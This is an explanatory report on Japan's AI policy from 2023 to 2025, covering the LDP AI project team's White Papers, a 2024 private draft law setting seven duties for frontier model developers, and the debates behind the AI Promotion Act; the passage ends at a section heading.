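# Japan's AI Strategy Council and the LDP AI Project Team's Legislative Proposals

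## What were the two bodies, and what came of the party team's 2023 White Paper?

Japan's policy on generative AI took shape in 2023 and 2024, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two groups worked on it at the same time. The Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the AI project team) was a group of lawmakers from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), chaired by Masaaki Taira. The AI Strategy Council was a government panel of outside experts, chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo. Both groups considered how Japan, which lagged in AI, could catch up and what rules the technology needed. In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act.

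### A party team and a government panel

An LDP project team has no official powers. Its members hear witnesses, write a proposal and send it to the party's Policy Research Council, whose approval makes it party policy. The AI project team belonged to the party's digital headquarters, which the title page of the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023), a general digital programme from the same spring, places under the Policy Research Council. A government advisory council works inside the executive. Ministers attend, officials prepare the papers, and the experts' advice goes directly to the people who run the ministries, though it is not binding. Neither body makes law, which only the Diet can do.

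Taira had experience in both the government and the party. He was a deputy minister in the Cabinet Office in 2019 and 2020, where his portfolio included IT policy and science and technology, according to TEAMZ's *Masaaki Taira*, a conference biography. He had also led an earlier party team on non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital certificate of ownership. He became its chair in January 2022, and the team published a white paper by the end of March.

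The AI project team's White Paper names Taira as chair and mentions no other officer. Akihisa Shiozaki, a former crisis-management lawyer who represents a district in Ehime, was the team's secretary general, according to a 2023 speaker biography, WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki*. The blogger nishio, in *We won’t build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, reposted a machine translation of a CNET Japan report that calls him "executive director", probably a different rendering of the same Japanese title. The McCain Institute's *Akihisa Shiozaki* describes him as the lead author of the White Paper, but such biographies tend to present their subjects favorably, and the team gave much of the credit for the drafting to outsiders.

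The AI Strategy Council first met on 11 May 2023, for forty minutes, at the prime minister's office. The minutes, the AI Strategy Council's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list eight members: four academics, a lawyer, and the heads of the companies Sony Research, Sakura Internet and Cork. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended, as did ministers or their deputies for science, digital affairs, cybersecurity, internal affairs, education and industry. Matsuo opened the meeting by saying that its task was to sort out the issues and so set the scope of later discussions. Hideki Murai, an adviser to the prime minister, then went through the main issues, and the members gave their views in turn. Murai also led the AI Strategy Team, the officials who prepared the Council's papers. Its roster, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩ戦略チーム 構成員名簿*, lists fourteen other members, from bodies including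 the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, four ministries and the privacy regulator.

### The White Paper of April 2023

The LDP set up the AI project team on 3 February 2023, and the team held seven hearings in seven weeks. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency came to the first, and later witnesses included Matsuo, the Sony researcher Hiroaki Kitano, the head of the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and an executive of Stability AI, which makes image generators. The draft, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), was ready by 30 March, and the final version followed in April. The summary of the final version, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), has the same five headings as the draft.

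A working group of outside experts did much of the work of sorting the issues and writing the text. It consisted of four lawyers, three of them from commercial law firms, and a consultant from McKinsey. *AI White Paper* (Sanbe, 2023), a notice on the website of one of the law firms, presented the White Paper as including the working group's own recommendations. Three of the people who helped the team, including Matsuo, joined the AI Strategy Council that May.

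The team began from the view that Japan was behind. Japanese researchers made up 1.5 per cent of the authors at a leading computer-vision conference the year before, compared with 45 per cent for China and 21 per cent for the United States. About 21 per cent of Japanese companies had adopted AI, compared with 44 per cent of American ones. The Swiss business school IMD ranked Japan 29th of 63 countries in digital competitiveness and last in the use of data. The government had issued or updated an AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022, but it had no plan for an "AI Strategy 2023" and intended instead to report progress in one chapter of its general innovation strategy.

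The team's leading request was for a new basic national strategy, with a single "command post" for AI policy and more staff to run it. Many of its other, more practical requests concerned foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of general data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Most of the experts the team consulted doubted that Japan could soon build a competitive foundation model from its own resources. The team therefore advised companies and researchers to learn on foreign models while the state kept funding basic research at home.

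Training such models takes enormous computing power. The team cited research in which performance rose sharply once training used between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a scale few Japanese organisations could afford. The team thought many of them needed temporary access to a very large machine for experiments. It pointed to the AI Bridging Cloud, a computing facility at the national research institute AIST, as a model for a shared national resource. It asked ministries to put public records into a form that developers could use for training, and to sponsor a large collection of Japanese text. It also wanted the government to start pilot projects immediately, such as using AI to draft ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, check application forms and take minutes. Finally, the team requested guidance on AI in schools and on how intellectual property law applies to generative AI.

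The Policy Research Council approved the paper, and the team handed it to Kishida on 9 May, according to machine-translated party news reposted in nishio's *AI web3 White Paper*. The AI Strategy Council held its first meeting two days later.

### The case against relying on soft law alone

In the White Paper's last chapter, on regulation, the team broke with the government's settled approach of soft law, meaning non-binding guidelines and standards that companies follow by choice. Hard law means statutes that the state can enforce. Since 2019 Japan had left AI in general to soft law and relied on existing statutes for particular fields such as medicine and transport. Governance was also a small part of its planning. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, counted the sentences about governance in national AI strategies and found that they made up 2.5 per cent of Japan's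 2022 strategy, compared with 24 per cent of Britain's 2021 strategy and 65 per cent of the European Union's 2020 white paper.

The team argued that the risks of a framework wholly unlike the Western one would sooner or later outweigh the benefits. Japan had chosen soft law to avoid holding back innovation, when nobody expected AI to spread so quickly. Since then, the EU had drafted a law that sorts AI risks into four classes and regulates each according to its severity, American legislators had worked on bills of their own, and the two sides had begun to develop compatible rules. China already had binding rules in force. AI services were increasingly crossing borders, and the leading foundation models came mainly from Western companies. In the team's view, Japan's AI market would probably end up isolated if its rules stayed very different from everyone else's.

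It then named three areas in which the government should consider specific measures, legislation included:

- **Serious violations of human rights.** The team's examples included criminal use of AI, systems that exploit children or people with disabilities, state surveillance of citizens and breaches of privacy.
- **National security.** Here it listed military use, cyberattacks, leaks of data and technology abroad, disinformation, and AI products with hidden spying functions.
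- **Interference in democratic processes.** This covered foreign meddling in elections, deepfakes of politicians, false accounts of history, and floods of machine-written comments on draft laws.

The team asked only that the government study the options, and it drafted no duties for anyone. It also thought that hard law alone could not keep up with AI, so guidelines and standards would have to fill the gaps. In the same chapter, it asked for less regulation, with faster exemptions for new businesses and an end to old rules that require paper documents or in-person inspection.

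The weak point in the argument is its assumption that Europe and the United States would keep moving closer together. By 2025, as Ichikawa observes, the second Trump administration and the Paris AI summit had shifted the international debate towards innovation. The White Paper omits a stronger reason for legislation in these three areas, which is that guidelines have limits. According to Ichikawa, they work in Japan because most companies there accept such norms, but they often fail to reach small firms, and malicious actors ignore them. Much of the team's list consists of things that malicious actors do.

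### Which requests the government met

The team's second White Paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), called the first one the "Big Bang" of AI in Japan and said that most of its recommendations had become reality. Judging whether the team influenced those outcomes means checking whether it asked before the government acted, whether it asked for something specific, whether a government document gives it credit, and whether the government would probably have acted anyway.

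There is little evidence of how much credit the party team's 2023 White Paper deserves for government AI policy. The AI Strategy Council published its first paper, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), on 26 May 2023 as a reference for officials. Its members said they wrote it because the technology was changing rapidly and the G7 had met in Hiroshima that month. The Council's summary, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）*, lists the government's AI Strategy 2022 and its 2019 principles as the paper's predecessors, but not the party's White Paper. The Internal Affairs ministry did post the team's 2024 White Paper on its website as reference material, so officials had access to the team's work. The claims that this work shaped policy come from the party itself, and the Liberal Democratic Party's 2026 proposals still dated its national AI strategy from the spring of 2023.

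The result of the White Paper that the party cites most readily is the AI Strategy Council. The team had called for a command post at the end of March, before the Council was set up, but the Council was only an expert advisory panel. The officials in the AI Strategy Team were closer to a command post, though they did this work alongside their regular jobs. ChatGPT is an obvious alternative explanation for the Council. According to Ichikawa, it had stirred up interest in AI risks in Japan before the Cabinet Office set up the Council. Japanese governments had also convened expert councils for earlier AI strategies. The White Paper may well have hastened the decision, but we can't tell from the timing alone.

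In 2023, the Council's members kept the existing basic strategy rather than adopting a new national one, and generative AI went into the government's general innovation strategy for the year, as Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* records. This was the arrangement the team had complained about. A separate national plan for AI came only on 23 December 2025, when the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan. In the English version, the Cabinet Office (2026) wrote that the time had come to "build and execute a national strategy for AI".

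The Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on generative AI that the G7 leaders launched in May 2023, came about mostly because Japan held the G7 presidency. The talks led to guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Fact Sheet of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). The team had urged the government to use the summit to take an active part in writing international rules, but it had not proposed a process or a code. The government had little need of that urging, since it was hosting the summit and generative AI was in the news every day. The McCain Institute credits Shiozaki with a central role in the process but does not describe what he did.

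Before the party team was formed, the Internal Affairs ministry had published guidelines on AI for business in 2017 and 2019, and the industry ministry had done so in January 2022. In June 2023 the Council told the two ministries to merge these texts and update them for generative AI. The resulting AI Guidelines for Business came out in April 2024. On this subject the White Paper had asked only for a discussion of how companies should govern AI, with guidelines "if necessary".

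The team's strongest claim to influence rests on its smaller requests. It had asked for large-scale computing time for limited periods, on the model of the AI Bridging Cloud. The education and science ministry's *How AI will transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024) describes a programme that AIST then opened, in which developers of large language models could reserve 40 to 80 of the facility's nodes for up to 60 days. The programme closely matches the request, although the team had taken the idea from a facility that the state already ran. The paper also lists work on training language models on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The team had also asked for early guidance on whether pupils may use language models, and by December 2023 the government had issued some, along with a common policy on generative AI in the ministries. In March 2024 a government subcommittee set out a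 general understanding of how copyright law applies to AI. Officials could hardly have avoided these questions for long, but the team had specified what it wanted them to produce in each case.

The team's 2024 claim is fair if a recommendation counts as realised once the government has done something in the same field. It looks weaker when the recommendations are weighed by importance. By April 2024 the government had written no new basic strategy and put no law in place in any of the three areas of risk. In February 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute still described the country as promoting AI safety mainly through soft law, with the need for regulation under consideration.

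### The December 2023 recommendation and the AI Safety Institute

On 14 December 2023 the Liberal Democratic Party's digital headquarters issued *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), a two-page text on AI safety. It first praises the government's quick work since the spring, which the party attributed in part to the White Paper. It then warns that other countries were already looking beyond rule-making. In November Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States had founded institutes to study the subject. Eighteen countries had agreed on guidelines for secure AI development, and the American president had signed an executive order.

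The party asked for a Japanese institute as soon as possible. It was to span the ministries, bring in specialists in national security and cybersecurity as well as AI, and work closely with its British and American counterparts. It would write standards, research safety and train people in AI governance. The party also wanted full-time staff for the AI Strategy Team, whose members all had other jobs. The Cabinet Office has long had little AI expertise of its own and, as Ichikawa explains, borrows staff for short periods, mostly from the Internal Affairs and industry ministries.

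The government opened the AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024. Within the year, the institute had published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Few of the party's requests were as specific as this one or produced a result as quickly. But Ichikawa dates the government's announcement of the institute to December 2023, the month after the British summit and the same month as the party's request. Ichikawa treats the announcement as a response to the British and American institutes, which the party also cited as its reason for asking. Lawmakers and officials were most likely reacting to the same events, and the recommendation probably added political backing to a plan already close to a decision.

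The White Paper acknowledges that the government was already working on guidelines for business. It added one new demand, that the government move towards legislation to make sure companies complied. The guidelines of April 2024 remained voluntary. By then, some members of the team's working group had stopped waiting for the ministries and written their own outline of a law, which they presented to the team on 16 February.

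## What would the 2024 draft law have required of frontier AI developers?

In an outline of 16 February 2024, volunteers from the Liberal Democratic Party team's working group proposed a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI (tentative name)" for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The outline consisted of 19 slides and contained no statutory text. The state would name the developers subject to the law, who would have to meet seven duties and report on them regularly. They would face fines or criminal penalties for violations. Industry would write the detailed rules. The proposal never reached the Diet as a bill, but the party's second White Paper took up its central idea that April.

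### The authors and the status of the draft

Four lawyers and a professor wrote the 2024 draft. Keiji Tonomura and Hayato Maruta worked at the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, and Atsushi Okada worked at another firm, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. The fourth lawyer was Masaharu Koyano. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, had briefed the AI project team on European and American information law two weeks earlier. Okada's given name sometimes appears in English texts as "Jun", another reading of the same character, but his firm's profile, *Atsushi Okada*, uses "Atsushi".

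Several of the five also advised the government. Okada was on the AI Strategy Council's first membership list, from May 2023. Maruta helped compile the AI Guidelines for Business as a member of a government committee, according to Chambers' *About Hayato Maruta*. By December 2024, Ikegai and Tonomura belonged to the AI legal study group, experts the government had asked to examine whether Japan needed an AI law. Both names appear in the minutes of a joint meeting, the AI Strategy Council and AI legal study group's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

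Despite these connections, the draft was not an official text. *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), an English summary from the law firm Atsumi & Sakai's Policy Research Institute, calls it a "private proposal". Press reports that February made the plan sound further along. In *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, the Reuters journalists Sugiyama and Komiya relayed a report in the Nikkei newspaper that the party would propose that the government introduce a law on generative AI within 2024, with penalties for foundation model developers such as OpenAI. The draft included penalties, but it named no company and left the starting date to be decided later.

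### Why the drafters wanted a law

Japan already had a draft of the AI Guidelines for Business, which covered developers, providers and users. It also had the principles and code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, but these left each country to decide how to make companies comply. The drafters proposed legally binding rules only for developers of frontier models. They argued, as the party's 2023 White Paper had, that Japan was diverging from the other major powers.

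The drafters had stronger evidence from the EU and China than from the United States. The EU had reached a political agreement in December 2023 on its AI Act, which set duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that posed systemic risks. Since August 2023, China had required providers of generative AI to prevent discrimination, and to submit safety assessments if their models could sway public opinion. The drafters acknowledged that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies, so they pointed to a rule proposed in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to report certain transactions connected with training powerful models, with criminal penalties for violations.

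The 2024 draft then described two situations that Japan might face if it alone had no law.

- **An unknown foreign model.** A company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process builds a frontier model, and services based on it spread in Japan. The government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, so it can't even assess the risk. The drafters thought this could become a serious problem for economic security.
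- **An incident with a Western model.** In normal times, American and European developers might voluntarily give Tokyo some information. Once something goes wrong, however, they deal first with the authorities that have legal power over them. Those authorities receive the details while Japan learns less, and learns it later, and the harm may spread in the meantime.

The argument about incidents is the more convincing of the two, because large Western developers do business in Japan and have reason to obey its laws. A company with no office or assets there could ignore a Japanese order, and the drafters did not explain how the state would enforce it. But the argument shares the 2023 White Paper's assumption that Western regulation would keep advancing. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) later described Japan, the United States and the EU as all slowing down.

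Both situations involve missing information, which is a reason to make companies tell the government about a model and its risks. It is a much weaker reason for Japan to also make them pay for research on the social effects of AI.

### Which developers the law would cover

The state would first have named developers of foundation models of "a certain scale and purpose" as designated developers, and only they would have had the seven duties. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute said the proposal was not meant for small models or startups. The slides contain no such exemption, so whether a startup was covered would have depended on where the state set the threshold.

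The drafters did not set a threshold for which developers the law would cover. They suggested possible measures of scale and purpose, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data and whether the model was general-purpose. Each would have covered a different set of companies. A parameter count is easy to check if the developer discloses it, but a small model can be very capable. Whether a model is general-purpose is weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

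They also left open how the state would identify the companies. It could require developers to register, and the law might then need a penalty for those who didn't. Or it could designate developers itself, which might require powers to investigate. The choice matters most for foreign models the state doesn't know about, because their developers are the least likely to register.

The draft also left its territorial reach undecided. One option was to cover only models used in services offered in Japan. That would include an American company whose model ran inside a Japanese firm's product, even if the American company sold nothing directly to the Japanese public. The draft also listed as unresolved whether regulating foundation model developers was necessary and permissible at all, although the whole proposal assumed that it was.

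### The seven duties and their American source

The duties came from eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen leading AI companies in July and September 2023. The drafters turned seven of them into legal duties and set the two lists side by side, as in the table below. "Weights" are the numerical values that a model acquires in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

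| Duty in the 2024 draft | White House commitment |
|---|---|
| Test the safety of AI in especially high-risk areas, both internally and through outsiders, for example by red teaming | Red-team models internally and externally for misuse, social risks and national security risks, including biological and cyber threats |
| Share information about risks among companies and with the government | Share information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards |
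| Invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished weights | Invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights |
| Have third parties detect and report vulnerabilities | Give third parties incentives to find and report vulnerabilities |
| Adopt a way of notifying users that generative AI is in use | Develop tools, such as watermarks, that let users recognise AI-generated sound and images |
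| Publish the AI's capabilities and limits | Publish capabilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses |
| Promote research on the social risks of AI | Give priority to research on social risks, including bias and threats to privacy |
| No counterpart | Build frontier AI that helps solve society's greatest problems |

The drafters did not explain why they dropped the eighth commitment. It would have been a poor legal duty because inspectors could not easily tell whether a company had done enough for society. The opening part of the law would have given the government a similar task, which was to promote the use of AI to solve social problems through partnerships with companies, research grants, training and a stronger AI Safety Institute.

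Some of the Japanese duties are looser than the American commitments they were based on. The American commitment on AI-generated content refers to watermarks and records of where sound and images came from, so that people can recognise the material wherever it appears. A company might meet the Japanese duty with a notice inside its own chatbot, which would not help someone who later saw a fake video on social media. The American text on red teaming also lists the dangers to test for, while the Japanese text refers only to areas of especially high risk.

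Most of the duties would have required little new work from companies that had already made the promises in Washington. The main change for them would have been that a Japanese authority could check whether they kept those promises. Developers that had made no such promises, including any from outside the Hiroshima AI Process, would have faced new obligations.

The duties in the 2024 draft concerned the developer's procedures for testing, security and disclosure, whereas the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, regulates high-risk ones and sets requirements that models themselves must meet. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute noted that the proposal did not envisage immediate bans on particular models or services because of their content. The draft also did not require approval before release or include an express power to take a model off the market, so a developer could have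 carried out all seven duties properly and still released a dangerous model.

### Who would write the detailed rules

The draft law would have stated developers' duties, including the duty to test their models, in general terms. Each company or its industry association would have written and published standards or codes of conduct to fill in the details, such as how often to test a model, for what and how thoroughly. The state would have supervised the result, an arrangement lawyers call co-regulation.

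The drafters had in mind two precedents, the EU's AI Act and Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms, in force since 2021. The AI Act sets general requirements, which private standards bodies turn into technical standards. Under the Japanese law, the industry ministry designates large online marketplaces and app stores based on their sales in Japan. Those companies must disclose their terms to the businesses that trade through them, set up procedures for treating those businesses fairly and report to the ministry every year. The ministry hears from the people affected and publishes its assessment.

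The 2024 draft has the same sequence of designation, reporting and public assessment as the platform law. But the platform law has two advantages that would be hard to reproduce for AI. Sales are easier to measure than the "scale and purpose" of a model. Shops that trade on a marketplace also know how it treats them and can contradict its report, whereas few people outside an AI company can see how it tests its models or protects their weights. A regulator would need its own technical staff to catch a misleading report.

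The drafters had not decided how much rule-making to leave to industry. They asked whether private bodies should set standards, as in the EU, and whether they should certify companies. They also asked whether the law should require a code of conduct written with the help of other interested groups, citing the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission brings such groups together. These choices would have determined how strict the law was. For example, a developer allowed to write its own code could also set the standard by which officials later judged it.

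### Reports, inspections and penalties

Designated developers would report regularly to the state, or to a third party such as AISI, on how they were meeting their duties. The draft did not fix the interval, and it left open whether companies would also have to publish the reports. The state would review the reports with private bodies and publish its conclusions, and it could ask interested groups for their views. In certain cases it could require the developer to correct a problem.

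If a developer failed in its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further information and inspect the company's premises. The company could then face administrative fines and criminal penalties, and private certifiers could suspend or withdraw its certificate.

It is unclear which breaches the state could punish. One slide attaches penalties to breaches of the reporting duty and of official orders. The one-page summary at the end of the 2024 draft attaches them to breaches of "duties" and orders, which could include all seven duties. On the narrower reading, a developer that skipped its safety tests but honestly reported doing so would not be penalized unless it disobeyed an order to correct the problem. On the broader reading, skipping the tests would itself be punishable.

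The drafters set no penalty amounts and did not specify when penalties would be criminal rather than financial. Their comparison with other countries listed the EU's maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, depending on the violation. The entry for Japan listed only unspecified penalties, with the amounts left for further study. A small fixed fine would have had little effect on a company with revenue in the billions.

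### How the law would work in an incident

Suppose an American company builds a model that Japanese banks use for customer service. An attacker finds a way to make the model reveal account details, and criminals start using the method. Without a law, the Japanese government depends on what the company chooses to tell it.

Under the 2024 draft, the government would have designated the company before the attacks if the model passed the threshold and its use by Japanese banks was enough to bring the developer under the law. Officials would already have the company's latest report, explaining how it tested the model and handled vulnerabilities. Once the attacks began, they could demand an explanation, inspect the company's offices in Japan, require it to fix the weakness, and penalise it if it disobeyed an order.

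Even then, Japanese officials might not hear about the attack in time. The draft includes a duty to share information about risks, but it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The power to demand a report helps only once officials know that something has happened. Inspectors in Tokyo might also find only a sales team, with the engineers and their records in California. The drafters had complained that Japan would learn less than Western regulators, and later. Their proposal would have given officials a legal right to ask for details, but it did little to ensure that they heard as soon as Western regulators did.

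### Objections and the drafters' answers

There is little public record of how companies reacted to the draft. OpenAI and Amazon's Japanese cloud business appeared before the AI project team on 8 February, eight days before the presentation, but the listed subject was their products and plans. The AI Governance Association, an industry group, spoke on AI governance on 21 February. On 7 March the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Matsuo discussed government policy on advanced AI. The Liberal Democratic Party's list of hearings records the speakers and topics, but not what anyone said about the draft.

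Nine months earlier, in a paper for the AI Strategy Council of 26 May 2023, Okada had argued that it was unproductive to treat hard law and soft law as alternatives. Well-designed hard law could protect people's rights and also help companies by making their obligations more predictable, while guidelines could change along with the technology. He accepted the common objection that rules in a fast-moving field can quickly become obsolete and hold back innovation, and he opposed unnecessary regulation and state surveillance.

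The 2024 draft would have fixed a short list of duties in statute and left the details to codes that industry could revise without waiting for the Diet. This is a reasonable way to keep the rules from becoming outdated, but it makes the law less predictable, because a company could not know its actual obligations until the codes were written.

Okada had also written that, before regulating, the government should identify which problems are specific to AI and check whether existing laws and guidelines can deal with them. The draft only partly meets this test. The slides explain why Japan might lack information about a frontier model, but they do not show that existing law was inadequate for each of the seven duties.

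### How the party narrowed the idea in April 2024

The Liberal Democratic Party's second White Paper, dated 11 April 2024, came eight weeks after the presentation. Its slogan was to make Japan the "world's most AI-friendly country". It kept voluntary compliance with guidelines as the basis of Japanese policy and proposed adding only the minimum necessary hard law. The party argued that such rules need not conflict with innovation, because people and companies use AI more readily when they think it is safe.

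On this basis the party asked the government to create a minimal legal framework for AI models with "extremely large" risks, taking the volunteers' draft into account. The drafters had wanted to select developers by the scale and purpose of their models, which officials could try to measure in advance. The White Paper used the degree of risk instead, but did not define it. It listed dangers ranging from inaccurate answers to a possible loss of human control over a future general AI, which experts had warned about, but did not say which dangers would justify a law.

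The party also described the legal duties more narrowly, as minimum requirements on safety and transparency. That description easily covers red teaming and publishing a model's limits, but less clearly covers a duty to promote research on social risks. The party did not say which of the seven duties it wanted to keep, and it attached the draft's one-page outline, which still listed all seven and all the open questions. It asked the government to work out who the law should cover and what it should require, taking into account developments abroad and the Hiroshima AI Process. It also asked the government to consider whether existing sector laws needed revision for medicine, finance and self-driving vehicles, where a malfunction could do great harm.

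The White Paper is inconsistent about how firmly the party wanted a law. Its opening chapter says only that Japan needs to consider minimal hard law for extremely risky AI. The chapter on safety calls minimal legal duties necessary and formally recommends that the government put a framework in place. The party set no date for this, although it asked for measures against disinformation by that summer. The government therefore had the governing party's backing for a law on the riskiest models, with wide freedom to decide its contents and when to propose it.

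## Why did the AI Promotion Act of 2025 leave out most of the proposed duties?

The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed on 28 May 2025, contains no list of duties for frontier model developers and no penalties. It requires businesses to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harm caused by AI and advise the companies involved. In May 2024, officials had considered binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. The experts the government then consulted preferred to rely on existing laws and guidelines, although two of them had helped write the 2024 draft.

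### The officials' paper of May 2024

The AI Strategy Team began studying the question in November 2023, three months before the volunteers presented their draft to the party. Critics had told the officials that voluntary rules might not reduce the risks enough, and that healthy competition might even need regulation. The team set out its findings in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on possible rules for AI that the AI Strategy Council received on 22 May 2024.

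The officials distinguished developers from companies that provide or use AI, and high risks from low ones. They wanted no regulation for low-risk developers, many of which were startups or researchers. They relied mainly on existing laws in fields such as medicine and transport to govern risky uses there. They raised the possibility of a new law mainly for developers of large, high-risk models, noting that the EU and the United States had begun to place obligations on such companies.

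The officials' sketch of this law resembled the 2024 draft. The law would set basic requirements for managing risks and sharing information, and a specialist body such as AISI would work out the details with industry. The law would also cover foreign companies offering AI in Japan. But the officials listed no specific duties and left open whether Japan needed the law at all. They warned that a model's size might stop being a good guide to its abilities, and that Japan might struggle to enforce rules against companies operating online from abroad. Regulators who could not see inside the technology might also come to depend on the companies they supervised.

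The paper dealt separately with AI that people were likely to misuse. It proposed that the government investigate when such a system caused harm or seemed likely to, publish its findings and warn the public. In their summary slides, the officials added that the government should order improvements and name companies where necessary. The government's approach under the Act later included investigation and public naming, but not the power to order improvements.

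The Council's members supported the paper, according to the minutes of the meeting, the Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). One member expected criticism, but thought much of it would come from people misunderstanding each other. The member thought the discussion would improve once people specified which AI was high-risk and what rules suited it.

### The people who connected the party and the government

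Three people who helped write the 2024 draft were also advising the government. Okada attended the Council's May meeting as a member, while Tonomura and Ikegai joined the government's AI legal study group, set up in July 2024. Matsuo, who had briefed the party team in 2023, chaired both the study group and the Council. The Cabinet Office had reported to the team on the new Council in May 2023. The joint meetings recorded in the government's minutes were between the Council and the study group, and did not include the party team.

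By December 2024 Taira, the team's former chair, was digital minister under the new prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba. In a written statement for the joint meeting of 26 December, he cited the team's goal of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country but did not mention legal duties for frontier developers.

The experts could therefore easily have learned about the draft, but there is no record of whether its drafters defended it. The Cabinet Office left most speakers' names out of its summaries of the members' discussions. Neither the officials' May paper nor the study group's draft report mentioned the party's proposal. The study group even wrote that Japan had not been examining a law specific to AI, which was true of the government only if the May paper didn't count.

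### What companies told the study group

The study group first met on 2 August 2024, together with the Council. The group's 14 members included academics, lawyers, the head of AISI, and people from industry and a consumer organisation. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), Prime Minister Kishida asked them to balance innovation with safety, keep the rules flexible, follow international standards and consider how the government bought and used AI. Whether Japan needed a law was still undecided.

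One member wanted new regulation to be restrained, but suggested that model developers report serious incidents and report regularly on how they managed risks. This resembled the reporting duty in the 2024 draft, and would have covered incidents more clearly. Another member had explained Japan's business guidelines to foreign companies, which lost interest when they heard there were no penalties. Someone else warned that rules stricter than America's would remove the advantage of developing AI in Japan.

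Most of the companies that addressed large models at the September hearings opposed special rules for them. The Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) covers the 10 September hearing, which included two Japanese AI companies. ABEJA argued that the risks depended on how people used a model, so rules for particular uses were enough. It also saw little value in making developers disclose their red teaming before they had a common method, because nobody could compare the results.

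Preferred Networks challenged the main purpose of the 2024 draft, which was to get information from foreign developers. The company argued that frontier model rules were largely about national security, and that foreign companies would not realistically give Japan security information even if a law required it. It also thought that regulating by size made little sense when training data quality increasingly mattered more, and that heavy reporting duties would cost startups too much.

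Two days later the group heard from larger companies, as the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) records. Google wanted the government to apply existing laws and legislate only where it found gaps. Meta, which releases models that others can modify, objected to holding the original developer responsible for what later users did. The telecommunications company NTT wanted to start with guidelines and add binding rules once there were real cases of harm to base them on.

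Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, by contrast, proposed requiring developers of very risky models to notify the government, and requiring a licence for the computing infrastructure behind those models. The threshold would depend on the computing power used in training, which infrastructure companies could measure without looking inside the model. This offered the state a way to find developers that did not come forward, a problem the 2024 draft had left open. Microsoft conceded that computing power might become a poorer measure as small models improved, but argued that using it would keep Japan in line with the United States and Europe.

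These companies had an obvious interest in avoiding new obligations, but some of their objections were practical and difficult to answer. After the September hearings, one member thought that companies had generally made a persuasive case for relying on guidelines and existing laws, while another said that guidelines lacked force.

### The reasoning in the interim report

The AI legal study group presented its conclusions on 26 December in a draft interim report, *中間とりまとめ（案）* (2024). The group accepted that penalties make a law easier to enforce. But it said legislators would have to define precisely what they were restricting, which takes time and makes the rules less flexible. The members also worried that Japanese companies, which tend to take compliance seriously, would hold back from useful research for fear of breaking a new law. They therefore wanted binding restrictions only where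 voluntary efforts could not be expected to work.

The group recommended a law as well as guidelines, because it thought that even a law without penalties could influence companies at home and abroad by stating their responsibilities. It proposed a statutory headquarters for AI policy and a national plan. The government would also write guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, study how companies developed and used AI, and investigate serious incidents. Investigators would need information from businesses, so the group wanted the law to let the government ask Japanese and foreign companies to cooperate.

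The group was cautious about selecting companies by the size of their models. Other countries used thresholds based on computing power or numbers of users, but developers were now building smaller models that were highly capable. The group concluded that the government should study which criteria to use. The group's concern was a good objection to a fixed size threshold, but not to regulating powerful models in general, and the 2024 draft had not relied on scale alone.

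The argument for relying on existing laws had a larger gap. In a table matching risks with the laws that dealt with them, the group entered "none" for the risk that humans might lose control of a future general AI. The party had mentioned the same danger when it called in April for a minimal law. The group recommended considering further legislation later for new risks that existing rules could not handle.

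The group also cited an international survey by the consultancy KPMG in which only 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought current laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share among the 17 countries surveyed. Some 77 per cent thought AI needed regulation. Public opposition is therefore an unlikely explanation for leaving out the seven duties, although the survey does not show that people wanted those particular duties.

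One member gave a more practical reason for avoiding penalties, according to the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). The member said that if the first law punished companies, people would become preoccupied with the exact wording of its duties, so it was better to begin with a flexible system and consider the next step after some experience. Another member said that hard law had a large effect on foreign companies.

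### From the draft report to the Act

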